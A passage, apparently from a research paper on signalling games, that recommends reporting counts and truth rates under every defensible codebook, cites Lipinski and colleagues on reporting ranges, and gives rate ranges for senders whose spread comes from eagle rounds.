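- **Counts for each signal and sender.** With these, readers can leave out commands, ignored signals or an unusual sender and recalculate the rate.
- **The rates under every defensible reading.** These should appear one by one as well as a range, because two senders' ranges can overlap even if one of them does better under every shared codebook.

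Not every codebook is defensible. The excluded-states reading always gives 100 per cent when the observer scores the same record, so it adds nothing to the range. A stipulated codebook is not defensible if receivers' responses contradict it and no payoff enforces it, so the 8 per cent figure for sender 1 is excluded. The observer should not drop a reading merely because its result is inconvenient, and choosing the readings before scoring is the safest way to avoid this.

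Lipinski and colleagues provide a partial precedent for publishing such a range. They built their dictionaries with many combinations of settings, and reported the average, highest and lowest results for how common each kind of message was. For example, words for a number made up 34 per cent of messages on average, but anywhere from none to 99.7 per cent depending on the settings.

Sender 1's signals are true 82 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 62 per cent when the signals are shuffled and the codebooks are held fixed. A is true 60 to 80 per cent of the time and B 91 to 97 per cent. The spread comes entirely from the 100 eagle rounds, so an observer could narrow the range by studying how receivers behave when there is an eagle.
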